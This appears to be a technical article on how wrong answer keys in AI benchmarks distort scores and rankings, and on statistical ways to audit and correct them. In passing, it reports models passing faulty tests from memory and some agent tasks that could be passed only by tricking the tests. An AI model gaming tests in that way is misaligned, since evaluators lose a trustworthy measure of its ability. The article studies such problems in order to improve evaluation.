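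A list of suspect questions can also help find models that repeat the key's mistakes. Land and Bikel's panel included six reward models, which score responses and help train chatbots. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key on 78% of the detected errors, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them, but the marks alone are not enough to tell which.

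### Items that go against the rest

Truong and colleagues reach a similar test by starting from an assumption implicit in every leaderboard, that a model's total score contains everything its marks reveal about its ability. Two models with 80 marks out of 100 then count as equally able, whichever items they got right. Suppose also that, at a given ability, success on one item says nothing about success on another. Truong and colleagues show that the assumption about totals can then hold only if a single ability underlies the whole benchmark and every item follows the Rasch model, the simplest curve in item response theory:

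probability of a mark = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Questions differ only in difficulty, and on each one a more able model is more likely to be marked correct. Models marked correct on one question should therefore tend to do better on any other.

For example, suppose half of the models are weak and half are strong. The weak ones are marked correct on item 1 40% of the time and on item 2 30% of the time, and the strong ones 80% and 90%. Each item's average success rate is 60%, so if the marks were unrelated, models would be marked correct on both items 36% of the time. The actual rate is (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9)/2, or 42%. Now suppose the key for item 2 is wrong, and weak models are marked correct on it 25% of the time and strong ones 5%. Unrelated marks would give a rate of 9% for both items, but the actual rate is 7%. The association is now negative, which is impossible under the Rasch model.

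Truong and colleagues compute three statistics to detect such reversals. The first is the item's average tetrachoric correlation with every other item. A tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely two hidden continuous quantities are related, assuming that each item is marked right when its quantity crosses a threshold. The second, item scalability, compares the sum of the item's covariances with all the other items to chance variation. The third is the correlation between the marks on the item and the models' total scores. If a single ability explains performance on all the items, the first two statistics cannot be negative and the third must be positive, apart from sampling error. Reviewers start with the items that fall furthest below these ranges.

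Truong and colleagues tested the statistics on 997 GSM8K items, 88 of which Vendrow and colleagues had earlier marked as invalid. All three statistics found these items faster than looking for disagreement among models did. But with each statistic, invalid items soon became harder to find, and each found partly different items. An expert who reviewed items flagged by the statistics also found 16 invalid ones that the earlier annotations had missed.

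The reported precision of "up to 84%" comes from a second exercise. For each of nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues ranked the items by average tetrachoric correlation and had people with relevant knowledge review the 50 most suspicious. Two medical professionals checked the medical questions, for instance, and a native speaker checked a Thai exam. On one benchmark, 42 of the 50 had a real fault, and on the others fewer did. The 84% isn't comparable with Land and Bikel's 95%, because ambiguous items and grading faults count as hits here. Going by the team's count for the first 100 GSM8K items, even reviewing that benchmark in random order would have a precision of about 30%.

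DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after GSM8K was revised. A jump that large is possible only if many models have similar scores, as they do on an old benchmark where most models score well. Grading faults, the most common kind of fault that Truong and colleagues found on GSM8K, can also shift ranks. The grader takes the last number in a response as its answer, so it can reject a correct response that ends by repeating a figure from the question. It also rejects "3 PM" when the key has "15:00".

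Reviewing responses as well as keys takes time, so Truong and colleagues tried using a language model for the first review. They gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K items with their keys and some sample responses. When it marked an item invalid, it was right 98% of the time. They also found that the statistics work better with more models from more sources, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

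The method's weak point is that it gives each model a single ability. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the marks of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Of two models whose totals differed by only seven items, one was stronger at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. In a task about following directions, the 145 items whose answer is "No" and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" formed separate groups, and different models did better on each.

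Differences like these can make a sound item look faulty. Suppose half the models lean towards "yes" and get 90% of the "yes" items and 60% of the "no" items right, while the other half do the reverse. The chance that a model gets both a "yes" item and a "no" item right is then 54%, compared with 56.25% if results on the two items were unrelated. The association is negative even though the key has no errors. If only a few items have the answer "yes", they could all end up near the top of the list of suspect items.

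### Items that every model fails

Before drawing any curves, Land and Bikel set aside the items on which every model got the same mark, because these have no pattern to fit. On 27 of them, every model apart from the reward models disagreed with the key. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged that the reference answer was wrong on 22 and that the other five were a matter of taste. They found none that was simply a hard question with a correct key.

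Exams written for people can give a different result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on statistics exams and checked every multiple-choice question where at most one model's answer matched the key. Two questions, both from a high-school exam, had wrong keys. The rest were difficult but correctly keyed, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

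The models' answers, as opposed to their marks, help to sort such items. If the reference is wrong, the models should converge on one alternative, whereas their answers to a hard question may be scattered. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) found that twelve models all missed 107 of 3,076 medical questions (3.5%), and flagged those on which at least eight models chose the same wrong option. Such agreement is weaker evidence of a wrong reference when there are fewer options. If twelve models choose at random among the wrong options, eight or more will agree about 6% of the time when there are three wrong options, but 39% when there are two. One of the study's four benchmarks offers only "yes", "no" and "maybe", so the threshold should be higher there. Even strong agreement can come from one attractive wrong option, as it did on the law questions described earlier.

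### Why hard benchmarks collect key errors

The largest test of what it means when every model misses a question comes from image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two other teams had relabelled by hand. According to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. All 66 classifiers in the paper's main group missed the same 1,892 images, and among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. The figure is 69% according to the older relabelling. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single kind of object, which is what someone looking for hard images would want.

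Guo explains the concentration with a short formula. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the full set, f the share of all images that survive the screen (here, images that every classifier misses), and c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

πc/f.

With π = 11.1%, f = 3.8% and a result of 61%, c is about 21%. It also follows that fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images passed the screen, so mislabelled images were more than 12 times as likely to pass. A stricter screen removes correctly labelled images faster than mislabelled ones. Each time the number of images that passed halved, the share of them with wrong labels rose about 1.4-fold.

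Many benchmark builders use such screens on purpose. Once models do well on a benchmark, builders often make a harder one by collecting new items and keeping those that current models fail. Guo counts Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks built this way. In the earlier example, the key was wrong on 3% of items, and a model was right on 99% of the sound items. Errors in the key caused 76% of that model's failures. A builder who kept only the items this model failed, without checking them, would have a benchmark whose key was mostly wrong.

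Guo replayed the selection rules of three published image benchmarks on the relabelled ImageNet images.

| Benchmark whose rule Guo replayed | Images that survive | Survivors with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard | 3.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.3% | 24.1% |

ImageNet-A is the exception. Its rule is the strictest of the three, but its measured rate of wrong labels is 24.1%, far below the 60.4% predicted by a curve that Guo fitted to other screens. The classifier has to choose among only the 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories that ImageNet-A uses, which makes the screen look stricter without making it better at finding wrong labels. When Guo let the classifier choose among all 1,000, the same rule let through 6.9% of the images, and 28% of these had a wrong label, close to the curve's prediction for a screen that strict.

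The replays don't measure the published benchmarks, whose builders started from other images and often cleaned up the result. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of single objects after the screen. One annotator checked 200 of the published images for Guo and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that could be decided, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The other 60 were unclear, so the error rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 7%, if all 60 labels were right, to 37%, if all were wrong.

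ImageNet-Hard has a worse key, with no correct label for 32% of the images that come from ImageNet. Yet the ranking of 103 classifiers changed little when Guo rescored them, accepting only categories that the relabelling had found in the image. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.93 (identical rankings give 1), so about 3.5% of all pairs of models changed places. Models in the top ten moved by at most two positions. Rescoring made 26% of the best model's errors correct, but it also made 13% of its correct answers wrong, because they had matched a label for something that was not in the image. Its score therefore rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

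It is unclear how far these percentages apply to language models. Even within image recognition, Guo's curve underestimated the share of mislabelled images for the strictest screens on two other image sets. On a newer version of ImageNet, it predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed would be mislabelled, but 67% were. But the mechanism does not depend on pictures, and the 27 items that Land and Bikel read are consistent with it.

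### What a list of suspects leaves out

All these methods rely on stronger models being more likely to be right. This assumption fails on items where strong models fall for the same plausible wrong option while weak models guess. The marks on such an item look like those on an item with a wrong key. Land and Bikel suspect that this happened on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts, where their method flagged six of 165 items. They counted all six as false alarms, but only because they treated every GPQA key as correct; checking the answers would have required specialists. They call the output "a review queue and not a relabeling". Deleting flagged items without reviewing them risks removing questions that expose a weakness common to the best models.

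The opposite failure is to miss an error that the models share with the key. All the models may, for instance, read an ambiguous question in the same way as its author. If every model gives the keyed answer, nothing in the matrix looks unusual. Vendrow and colleagues used a very broad rule, reading every item that at least one leading model got wrong, and still describe their count of faults as a lower bound. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, all twelve models matched the key on 47% of the questions, so disagreement could not have led a reviewer to any of those questions.

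Neither the number of flagged items nor the share of them that are faulty gives the error rate of the whole set, because unflagged items can be faulty too. Land and Bikel's method flagged 874 items, and GPT-5.4 classified 81% of them, about 710, as wrong or a matter of taste. It classified 3% of the unflagged items it checked the same way. If that 3% holds for all 18,290 unflagged items in the fit, about 550 more are faulty, which is over two fifths of all the faulty items.

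## Auditing a sample of the key by hand

To estimate how many errors a key contains, experts have to check items chosen by a known rule, including some that look perfectly sound.

The simplest rule is a random sample, in which every item has the same chance of selection. Suppose experts check 200 random items from a large benchmark and find 12 wrong reference answers, so that the estimate of e is 6%. The margin-of-error formula used earlier for scores would put the 95% interval at 2.7% to 9.3%, but that formula is unreliable for small shares. If the experts found no errors at all, it would give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval works better. For an observed share p in n items, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

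(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)))/(1 + z²/n)

which here gives 3.5% to 10.2%.

Key errors can shift the gap between two models by up to 2e, which is 7 points at the bottom of this range and more than 20 at the top. Reducing the margin to about one point either way would take roughly 2,200 items. A sample with no errors is more informative. If 200 random items contain none, the error rate is probably below 1.5%, because a higher rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. But 200 items spread over MMLU's 57 subjects leave only three or four per subject, far too few to estimate an error rate for each.

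### Weighting flagged and unflagged items

An auditor who already has a list of suspect items can use a stratified sample to estimate the key's error rate more precisely with the same amount of work. This means sampling the suspect items and the rest separately, then averaging the two error rates, weighted by the size of each group.

With the rates from Land and Bikel's study, 81% for the 874 flagged items and 3% for the 18,290 unflagged ones, the share of faulty items in the whole set is

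(874 × 81% + 18,290 × 3%)/19,164 = 6.6%.

An auditor who reviewed 200 items from each group and simply pooled the results would arrive at 42%.

With these rates, 400 reviews give a standard error of 0.9 percentage points if the auditor divides them in the best way, which is about 40 flagged items and 360 unflagged ones. A simple random sample would need about 750 reviews to match that. The ideal number of reviews for a group is proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate, and the flagged group is so small that uncertainty about it hardly affects the overall estimate. Someone who wants to repair the key should instead spend most of their time on flagged items.

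Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged items. If reviewers find 9 faults in a sample of 300, the Wilson interval for the fault rate is 1.6% to 5.6%, or about 290 to 1,020 faults among the 18,290 unflagged items.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Many audits review only the items that a strong model got wrong. Medical researchers used to do something similar when evaluating a new test, running a further test only on patients for whom the new test and the reference test disagreed. Epidemiologists call this discrepant analysis, and Alula Hadgu criticised it in *The Lancet* in 1996. It favours the new test because a recheck can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse.

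In the earlier example of 2,000 people, the two tests disagree on 460. Suppose a perfect third test settles all of these cases. The new test then gets credit for the 380 infections that only it detected. But both tests missed another 20 infected people, who are not rechecked and so still count as healthy people whom the new test correctly cleared. The new test's sensitivity is therefore measured as 950/980, or 96.9%, and its specificity as 970/1,020, or 95.1%, when both are really 95%.

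The bias is small here because the tests err independently. If the new test copied the reference, the two would never disagree, so there would be nothing to recheck, and the new test would appear to find 100% of infections instead of 60%.

In a benchmark audit, the choice of model can decide the ranking. Take again the invented key with 60 errors in 1,000 items, on which Model B leads although Model A is more accurate. Suppose the auditors never make a mistake, correct every wrong reference answer they see, and re-mark both models. If the two models' answers to the wrongly keyed items are unrelated, the expected scores are:

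| Items reviewed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| Those that A failed | 90.3% | 85.5% |
| Those that B failed | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| All | 89.7% | 85.4% |

Reviewing only the items B failed leaves B, the worse model, ahead. B gave the key's wrong answer on 30 items and was marked correct, so reviewers never check them. A answered most of those items correctly and still loses marks for them. Reviewing only the items A failed ranks the models correctly but slightly overstates A's lead.

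### Programming tasks that models failed

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered a selected group of tasks, the 138 of 500 that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

The reviewers found material faults in 82 tasks, the 59.4% mentioned earlier. In 49 tasks, the tests require details that a correct program need not have. One task, for example, requires a function name that the problem description never mentions. In another 26, the tests check for features the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug, but the task's tests come from a change that fixed three. The other seven have miscellaneous faults.

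The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, so for the whole benchmark it establishes only the minimum of 16.4% given earlier. The total would be about 19% if 3% of those 362 were faulty, and about 24% if 10% were. Checking a random sample of 60 of them would have narrowed this range considerably. If all 60 had been sound, the rate among the 362 would probably be below 5%, and the total below about 20%.

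The tasks o3 solved probably include some faulty ones. Tests that accept broken programs would make a task easier to pass and so keep it out of the review. A model can also pass a faulty test from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible, and that in one case the model recalled release notes describing the required change.

An audit of failures can still be useful if its conclusions are applied only to the group it covers. Terminal-Bench 3 tests AI agents on tasks they carry out on a computer. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined the 125 tasks, out of 639 in the benchmark's development record, that no model had legitimately passed. They ran each task's reference solution where they could, and also submitted empty solutions, which the tests should reject. For 78 of the 125, the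 reference solution passed and they found no other fault.

Of the other 47 tasks, 14 had a reference solution that failed its own tests, eight suffered mainly from technical breakdowns, and four could be passed only by tricking the tests. For the last 21, there was too little evidence to say whether a correct solution would pass. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues don't claim that these proportions hold for tasks that models passed. They also note that the reference solution had run only once for 53 of the 78 tasks found to be sound.

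### Physics questions that one model failed

Ansari and colleagues reviewed every question they selected from CMT-Benchmark and from CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges. For the other four benchmarks, physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run. The model had up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), and one attempt on the remaining two.

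The physicists blamed the model for only 12 of the 250 failures. They found faulty questions or references in 143 cases and grader errors in 95. The team then dropped the faulty questions, replaced the graders with a single AI-based one, and ran the models again on the remaining questions. The table shows average scores over four attempts, before and after these changes.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Questions dropped | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
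|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 of 100 | 13 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 26 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100 | 18 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202 | 86 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |

GPT-5.6-Sol, whose failures determined what the physicists reviewed, finishes first on all four benchmarks. It was already first on PRISM-Physics and HLE-Physics, and it rose from last on PHYBench and from second on UGPhysics.

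Dropping questions could explain the whole rise in GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics, but not on PHYBench. Its original score on HLE-Physics amounts to about 95.5 marks out of 202. If it earned none of those marks on the 86 dropped questions, it would have scored 95.5 out of 116, or 82%, with no change in its answers or the grading. That is more than its final score of 78.7%. On PHYBench, the same calculation raises its score only from 26.5% to 30.5%. Nearly all of the increase there must have another source, mainly the new grader, because the old one had rejected many correct answers for the way they were written.

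Dropping a faulty question is legitimate, and Ansari and colleagues note that the model had often answered such questions correctly. The problem is the faulty questions that stay. Gemini 3.1 Pro originally earned 86.5 marks out of 100 on UGPhysics, so it lost at least 4.5 when the team dropped 18 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol kept any marks it had earned on other faulty questions, because nobody reviewed the 78 questions it had passed. It ended up ahead of Gemini by four answers out of 328.

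GPT-5.6-Sol's final lead over Gemini on PHYBench is one answer out of 348. Correcting a single wrong reference answer among the 44 unreviewed questions could reverse their order, if GPT-5.6-Sol gave the same wrong answer and Gemini did not. The move from last place to near the top is much more secure, because it depends mostly on a grader that treated all three models alike.

GPT-5.6-Sol also ranked first among these three models on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, both before and after the repairs. Its failures did not determine which questions the physicists reviewed on those two benchmarks, so selection is unlikely to be the main reason for its strong results. The physicists found faults in 30 of 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 21 of 56 CritPt challenges, and these error rates need no correction for selection. On HLE-Physics, they found faults in 86 of the 98 questions they reviewed, which shows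 only that at least 43% of all 202 questions are faulty.

### Four audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Auditors of the same benchmark can report very different error rates. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, and its organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, which tends to raise the share of wrong answers in the key. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if this would take more than five minutes.

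FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research contradicted the reference answer for about 29% of them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis.

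One question that FutureHouse criticised asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The reference answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of this element. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases don't include it. The question's author could reply that oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table. An auditor could classify this as a key error, an ambiguous question or neither, depending on the definitions they use.

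The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the organisers' own two audits in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. In each, students from leading American universities solved 200 questions in full. When a student reported an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions of the kinds that had caused trouble. They estimated an error rate of 15.4% for the public set, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21% based on 200 questions.

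For biology, chemistry and health, the organisers found a rate of about 18%. Counting every question to which at least one reviewer objected raises the rate from the same reviews to 25%. The rule for combining reviewers' opinions therefore accounts for 7 of the 11 points between the organisers' figure and FutureHouse's, which was about 29%. The other 4 points could come from chance, from the inclusion of health questions, or from FutureHouse's reliance on published evidence.

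To see why this rule matters, suppose 10% of questions are faulty, and three independent reviewers each flag 80% of the faulty questions and 5% of the sound ones.

| Rule for calling a question faulty | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| At least one reviewer objects | 22.8% |
| At least two object | 9.6% |
| All three object | 5.1% |

Counting every objection more than doubles the true rate, mostly because of false alarms, and requiring unanimity halves it.

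The organisers defend the consensus rule by citing cases where one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. They add that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work and are hard to confirm in the literature. This is a fair objection to counting every unconfirmed answer as wrong, but it doesn't show that those answers are right, and a question's author who takes part in the discussion has an interest in defending the answer. Questions whose answers independent experts cannot confirm belong in a separate category.

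Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a category in *HLE-Verified*, their review of all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Independent reviewers first judged each question, answer and worked solution. Two expert teams then separately proposed repairs, and another group of experts made the final decision.

Not all of the 1,143 questions, or 46%, had a faulty key, because some needed only a better worked solution, which graders don't use, and others had formatting errors. The published scores allow a rough estimate of the rest. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the items whose question or answer changed, and 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If its results on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of that set. The same division gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining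 two. The 689 uncertain questions may contain further faults.

The audits compare as follows.

| Audit | Questions covered | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Organisers | Sample from all subjects | Experts agree on an objection | 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts agree on an objection | 18% |
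| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer objects | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Question, answer or worked solution needed revision | 46%, plus 28% uncertain |
| Ansari and colleagues | Text-only physics that GPT-5.6-Sol failed | Wrong answer or badly posed question | At least 43% of text-only physics |

None of these figures can be used as e without adjustment, because most of them count ambiguous questions as well as wrong reference answers. But they all indicate that the exam's fault rate is much higher than the 6% used in the worked examples.

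The ranking changed much less than the scores. The seven models that Zhai and colleagues tabulate gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points on the full set. None overtook another, although the revision separated two models that had been tied at 30%.

### Who reviews, and what they see

Physicists disagree often enough that relying on one reviewer is risky. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and chose different labels for 56 of them (29%). A third reviewer settled each dispute. The first two agreed on 71% of items, which is far from reliable, though random labelling with the same overall frequencies would have produced only about 47% agreement. In 34 of the disputes, both reviewers thought the model was not at fault but disagreed about whether to blame the question or the grader. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake.

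The remaining 54 failures had only one reviewer. At the same rate of disagreement, a second reviewer would have chosen a different label for about 15 of them.

A second reviewer is especially valuable when errors are rare. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of sound items will find an error rate of 2% even in a perfect key. If that reviewer finds a 3% error rate among unflagged items, most of those errors could be false alarms. If two reviewers made such mistakes independently, both would reject the same sound item only 0.04% of the time.

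Even several reviewers can miss faults. Three experts reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified before its release, and at least 82 faulty tasks still got through. Reviewers who work from the same description can overlook the same missing detail. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used an AI panel that was unanimous on 48 of 53 disputed runs, but its majority matched labels assigned by hand on only 41. An audit should therefore report how often reviewers agreed, without treating agreement as accuracy.

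What reviewers see before they decide can also influence the result. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, Ansari and colleagues asked each reviewer to outline a solution before reading the reference. On the other four benchmarks, reviewers saw the reference, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. Seeing this material saves time on hard problems, but a fluent wrong solution may persuade a reviewer who would not have reached it alone. If models share a mistake, reviewers can then introduce it into the corrected key.

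*HLE-Verified* shows how hard this influence is to detect afterwards. The AI system that proposed repairs saw earlier model responses, although experts made the final decisions. After the revision, all seven models scored higher on the revised items than on the whole set. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43.1% on the revised items and 29.0% overall. This may be because many of these questions were never very hard and had passed the original screen only because the key was wrong. But revisions biased towards the models' answers would also produce this gap.

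If reviewers record their own answers before seeing the models' answers, their answers can't be influenced by them. When solving every item would take too long, reviewers can compare the reference answer with the leading alternative, in random order and without being told which is which. Mixing in some unflagged items also helps, because reviewers who know that every item was flagged may start to expect errors. Reviewing these items also provides the unflagged part of the stratified estimate.

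Reviewers also need a rule for ambiguous items before they start. One UGPhysics question asks whether a particle on a damped spring can ever return to its resting position faster than it does at critical damping, the level of friction that brings it to rest soonest without overshooting. The reference answer is no, but the literal answer is yes, because a particle with less friction can reach that position sooner and swing past it. Whoever wrote the question may have meant "without overshooting", in which case the key is right and the question is badly worded. One competent reviewer could record this as a key error and another as an ambiguous item.

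Auditors can count an item as a key error only if the reference answer is wrong under every reasonable reading, and as ambiguous if at least two reasonable readings lead to different answers. Under this rule, the damped spring item is ambiguous. A PRISM-Physics question that asks for an electron's time of flight without giving its speed or the distance is also ambiguous if the rule covers questions that lack necessary information. Reporting the rates of key errors and ambiguous items separately lets readers choose which to use.

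Zhai and colleagues prefer to leave out doubtful items, arguing that a faulty item biases the comparison while a missing one mainly reduces coverage. But leaving them out can change what the benchmark measures. Among the questions that failed their first check, about two thirds or more of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities remained uncertain, while most answers in mathematics and biology could be judged right or wrong. Leaving out the uncertain items therefore gives mathematics and biology more weight in the score, so models strong in those subjects will rank higher.

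## Correcting the scores and ranking again

Researchers can change the faulty items and score every model again if experts review the whole benchmark. With only a reviewed sample, they can still estimate how much the answer key distorts each model's score and adjust for it. The methods rest on different assumptions, and some methods leave the wrong model in first place.

### Deleting items, repairing them or accepting more answers

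In the earlier example, 60 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and Model B scores higher although Model A is more accurate. Suppose the auditors have found all 60.

| What the auditors do with the 60 items | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2% | 85.7% | −0.5 |
| Delete them | 90.0% | 88.0% | 2.0 |
| Accept the right answer as well as the keyed one | 90.3% | 88.4% | 1.9 |
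| Replace the reference answer | 89.7% | 85.4% | 4.3 |

Deletion works if the gap between the models is about the same on the deleted items as on the rest. Here A is 40 points more accurate on the 60 deleted items, a much larger lead than it has on the rest, so deletion gives the right order but less than half of A's true lead. If B were 40 points more accurate on those items instead, B would be half a point more accurate overall, and deletion would wrongly put A first.

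Replacing the reference answer avoids this problem, but many faulty items have no single right answer. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up 15 benchmarks so that a perfect model could score 100%, and called the results "platinum benchmarks". Across 14 of them, they deleted 310 of 3,062 questions and gave only 26 a new answer. The other, a set of questions about images, needed new labels throughout. In a study by Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers rejected the labels of 2,916 ImageNet images, but a majority agreed on a replacement label for only 1,428 of them.

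Repairs can also introduce new mistakes. Spider 2.0-Snow tests whether AI systems can turn plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Its maintainers rewrote 71 of the 121 questions that have public answers, to make them clearer. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found that the rewriting lowered the share of faulty items only from 66.1% to 62.8% and added new errors to six items. One rewritten question defines a "percentage" of fatalities that could exceed 100%.

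If models help correct an answer key, the new key may favour their answers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a corrected key for a test of identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence. On the 211 items whose answer changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost five. It can't have memorised the new answers, because they didn't exist during its training. People made the final decisions, but models had helped to select the items for review and had highlighted candidate answers. The paper suggests reviewing a random set of unflagged items and repeating some reviews without the highlights, which would show how much the models' involvement affected the results.

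Accepting several answers suits ambiguous items, because a model gets the mark for any reasonable reading. But it assumes that every accepted answer is defensible. In the example, the keyed answers are wrong, so B keeps 30 marks that it should not have. This method can only raise scores. When Guo rescored ImageNet-Hard leniently, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the lenient rule still gave credit for matching original labels that were wrong. Strict rescoring, described earlier, also took away marks that models had earned from wrong labels, so the best score rose much less.

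### Weighting answers by their probability of being right

A latent class model can adjust the marks without any expert review. It estimates the probability that each option on an item is right, and a posterior-weighted score gives an AI model the probability of the option it chose instead of a mark of 0 or 1. In the earlier three-source example, the key is right on 94% of items, Model A on 90% and Model B on 85%. When the two models give the same answer and the key gives a different one, each model gets 0.90 of a mark instead of 0, and a model that gave the keyed answer would get 0.09.

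The average of these probabilities equals the Dawid-Skene algorithm's estimate of the model's accuracy, because the algorithm updates its accuracies by taking this average. Posterior weighting therefore has the same limits as Dawid-Skene. As shown earlier, it cannot change the order of two models when the only sources are those models and the key, and each source has a single accuracy.

It also gives too much credit when models share mistakes. In the version of the earlier example with shared mistakes, A and B would get almost a full mark each time they gave the same answer and it differed from the key, although only about half of those answers were right.

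*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) similarly argues that when an AI judge seems to favour some feature of a response, its preferences alone can't show whether it is biased or whether responses with that feature really are better. A "debiased" score therefore only reflects what the correction assumed. Correcting helps less as the feature's correlation with true quality rises, and starts to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. A few trusted labels are enough to test the assumption.

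### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Epidemiologists have used the Rogan-Gladen formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For a benchmark, the "disease" is a correct response and the test result is the mark. The starting point is the earlier formula for the score, in which T is true accuracy, s is the sensitivity and α is the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong response gets the mark:

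score = sT + α(1 − T) = α + (s − α)T.

Subtracting α and dividing by s − α gives

T = (score − α)/(s − α),

or in words, true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate). The denominator is the quantity J from the two-source example, since α is 1 minus the specificity.

In the example with 60 wrong reference answers, the key credits 94.3% of A's correct responses and 5.8% of its wrong ones. The formula gives A's true accuracy, (85.2 − 5.8)/(94.3 − 5.8), or 89.7%. B's rates are 96.8% and 20.6%, and the formula gives its true accuracy of 85.4%.

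An auditor who wants to save work might pool the two models' responses and use one pair of rates for both, 95.5% and 14.5%. The formula then gives 87.2% for A and 87.9% for B. This leaves B ahead, as any shared pair must, because subtracting one corrected score from the other leaves

T(A) − T(B) = (score(A) − score(B))/(s − α).

Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign of the difference. Since s − α is less than 1, the division also increases B's false lead from 0.5 to 0.6 points.

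*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared rates can mislead badly when an AI judge decides which answers are right. In simulations with a true difference of 5 points, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw marks. The effect of any mismatch between the models' rates is proportional to 1/J, so the problem is worse with weaker judges.

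Fiedler also compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, using two AI judges. In mathematics, J was fairly similar for the two models. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. A comparison of the biology results that used the same rates for both models ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence.

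Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and sharing rates only if the difference in J is small compared with its uncertainty, but warns that this check is necessary, not sufficient. In the example, J is 0.88 for A and 0.76 for B, but with 200 audited items the 95% interval for the difference would typically run from about −0.06 to 0.31. Because that interval includes zero, the rates would pass the check, even though sharing them puts the models in the wrong order.

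### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects each score without estimating s or α. Experts audit a random sample of m items and work out the mark each response should have received. The corrected score is

score + (1/m) × the sum of (true mark − key mark) over the audited items.

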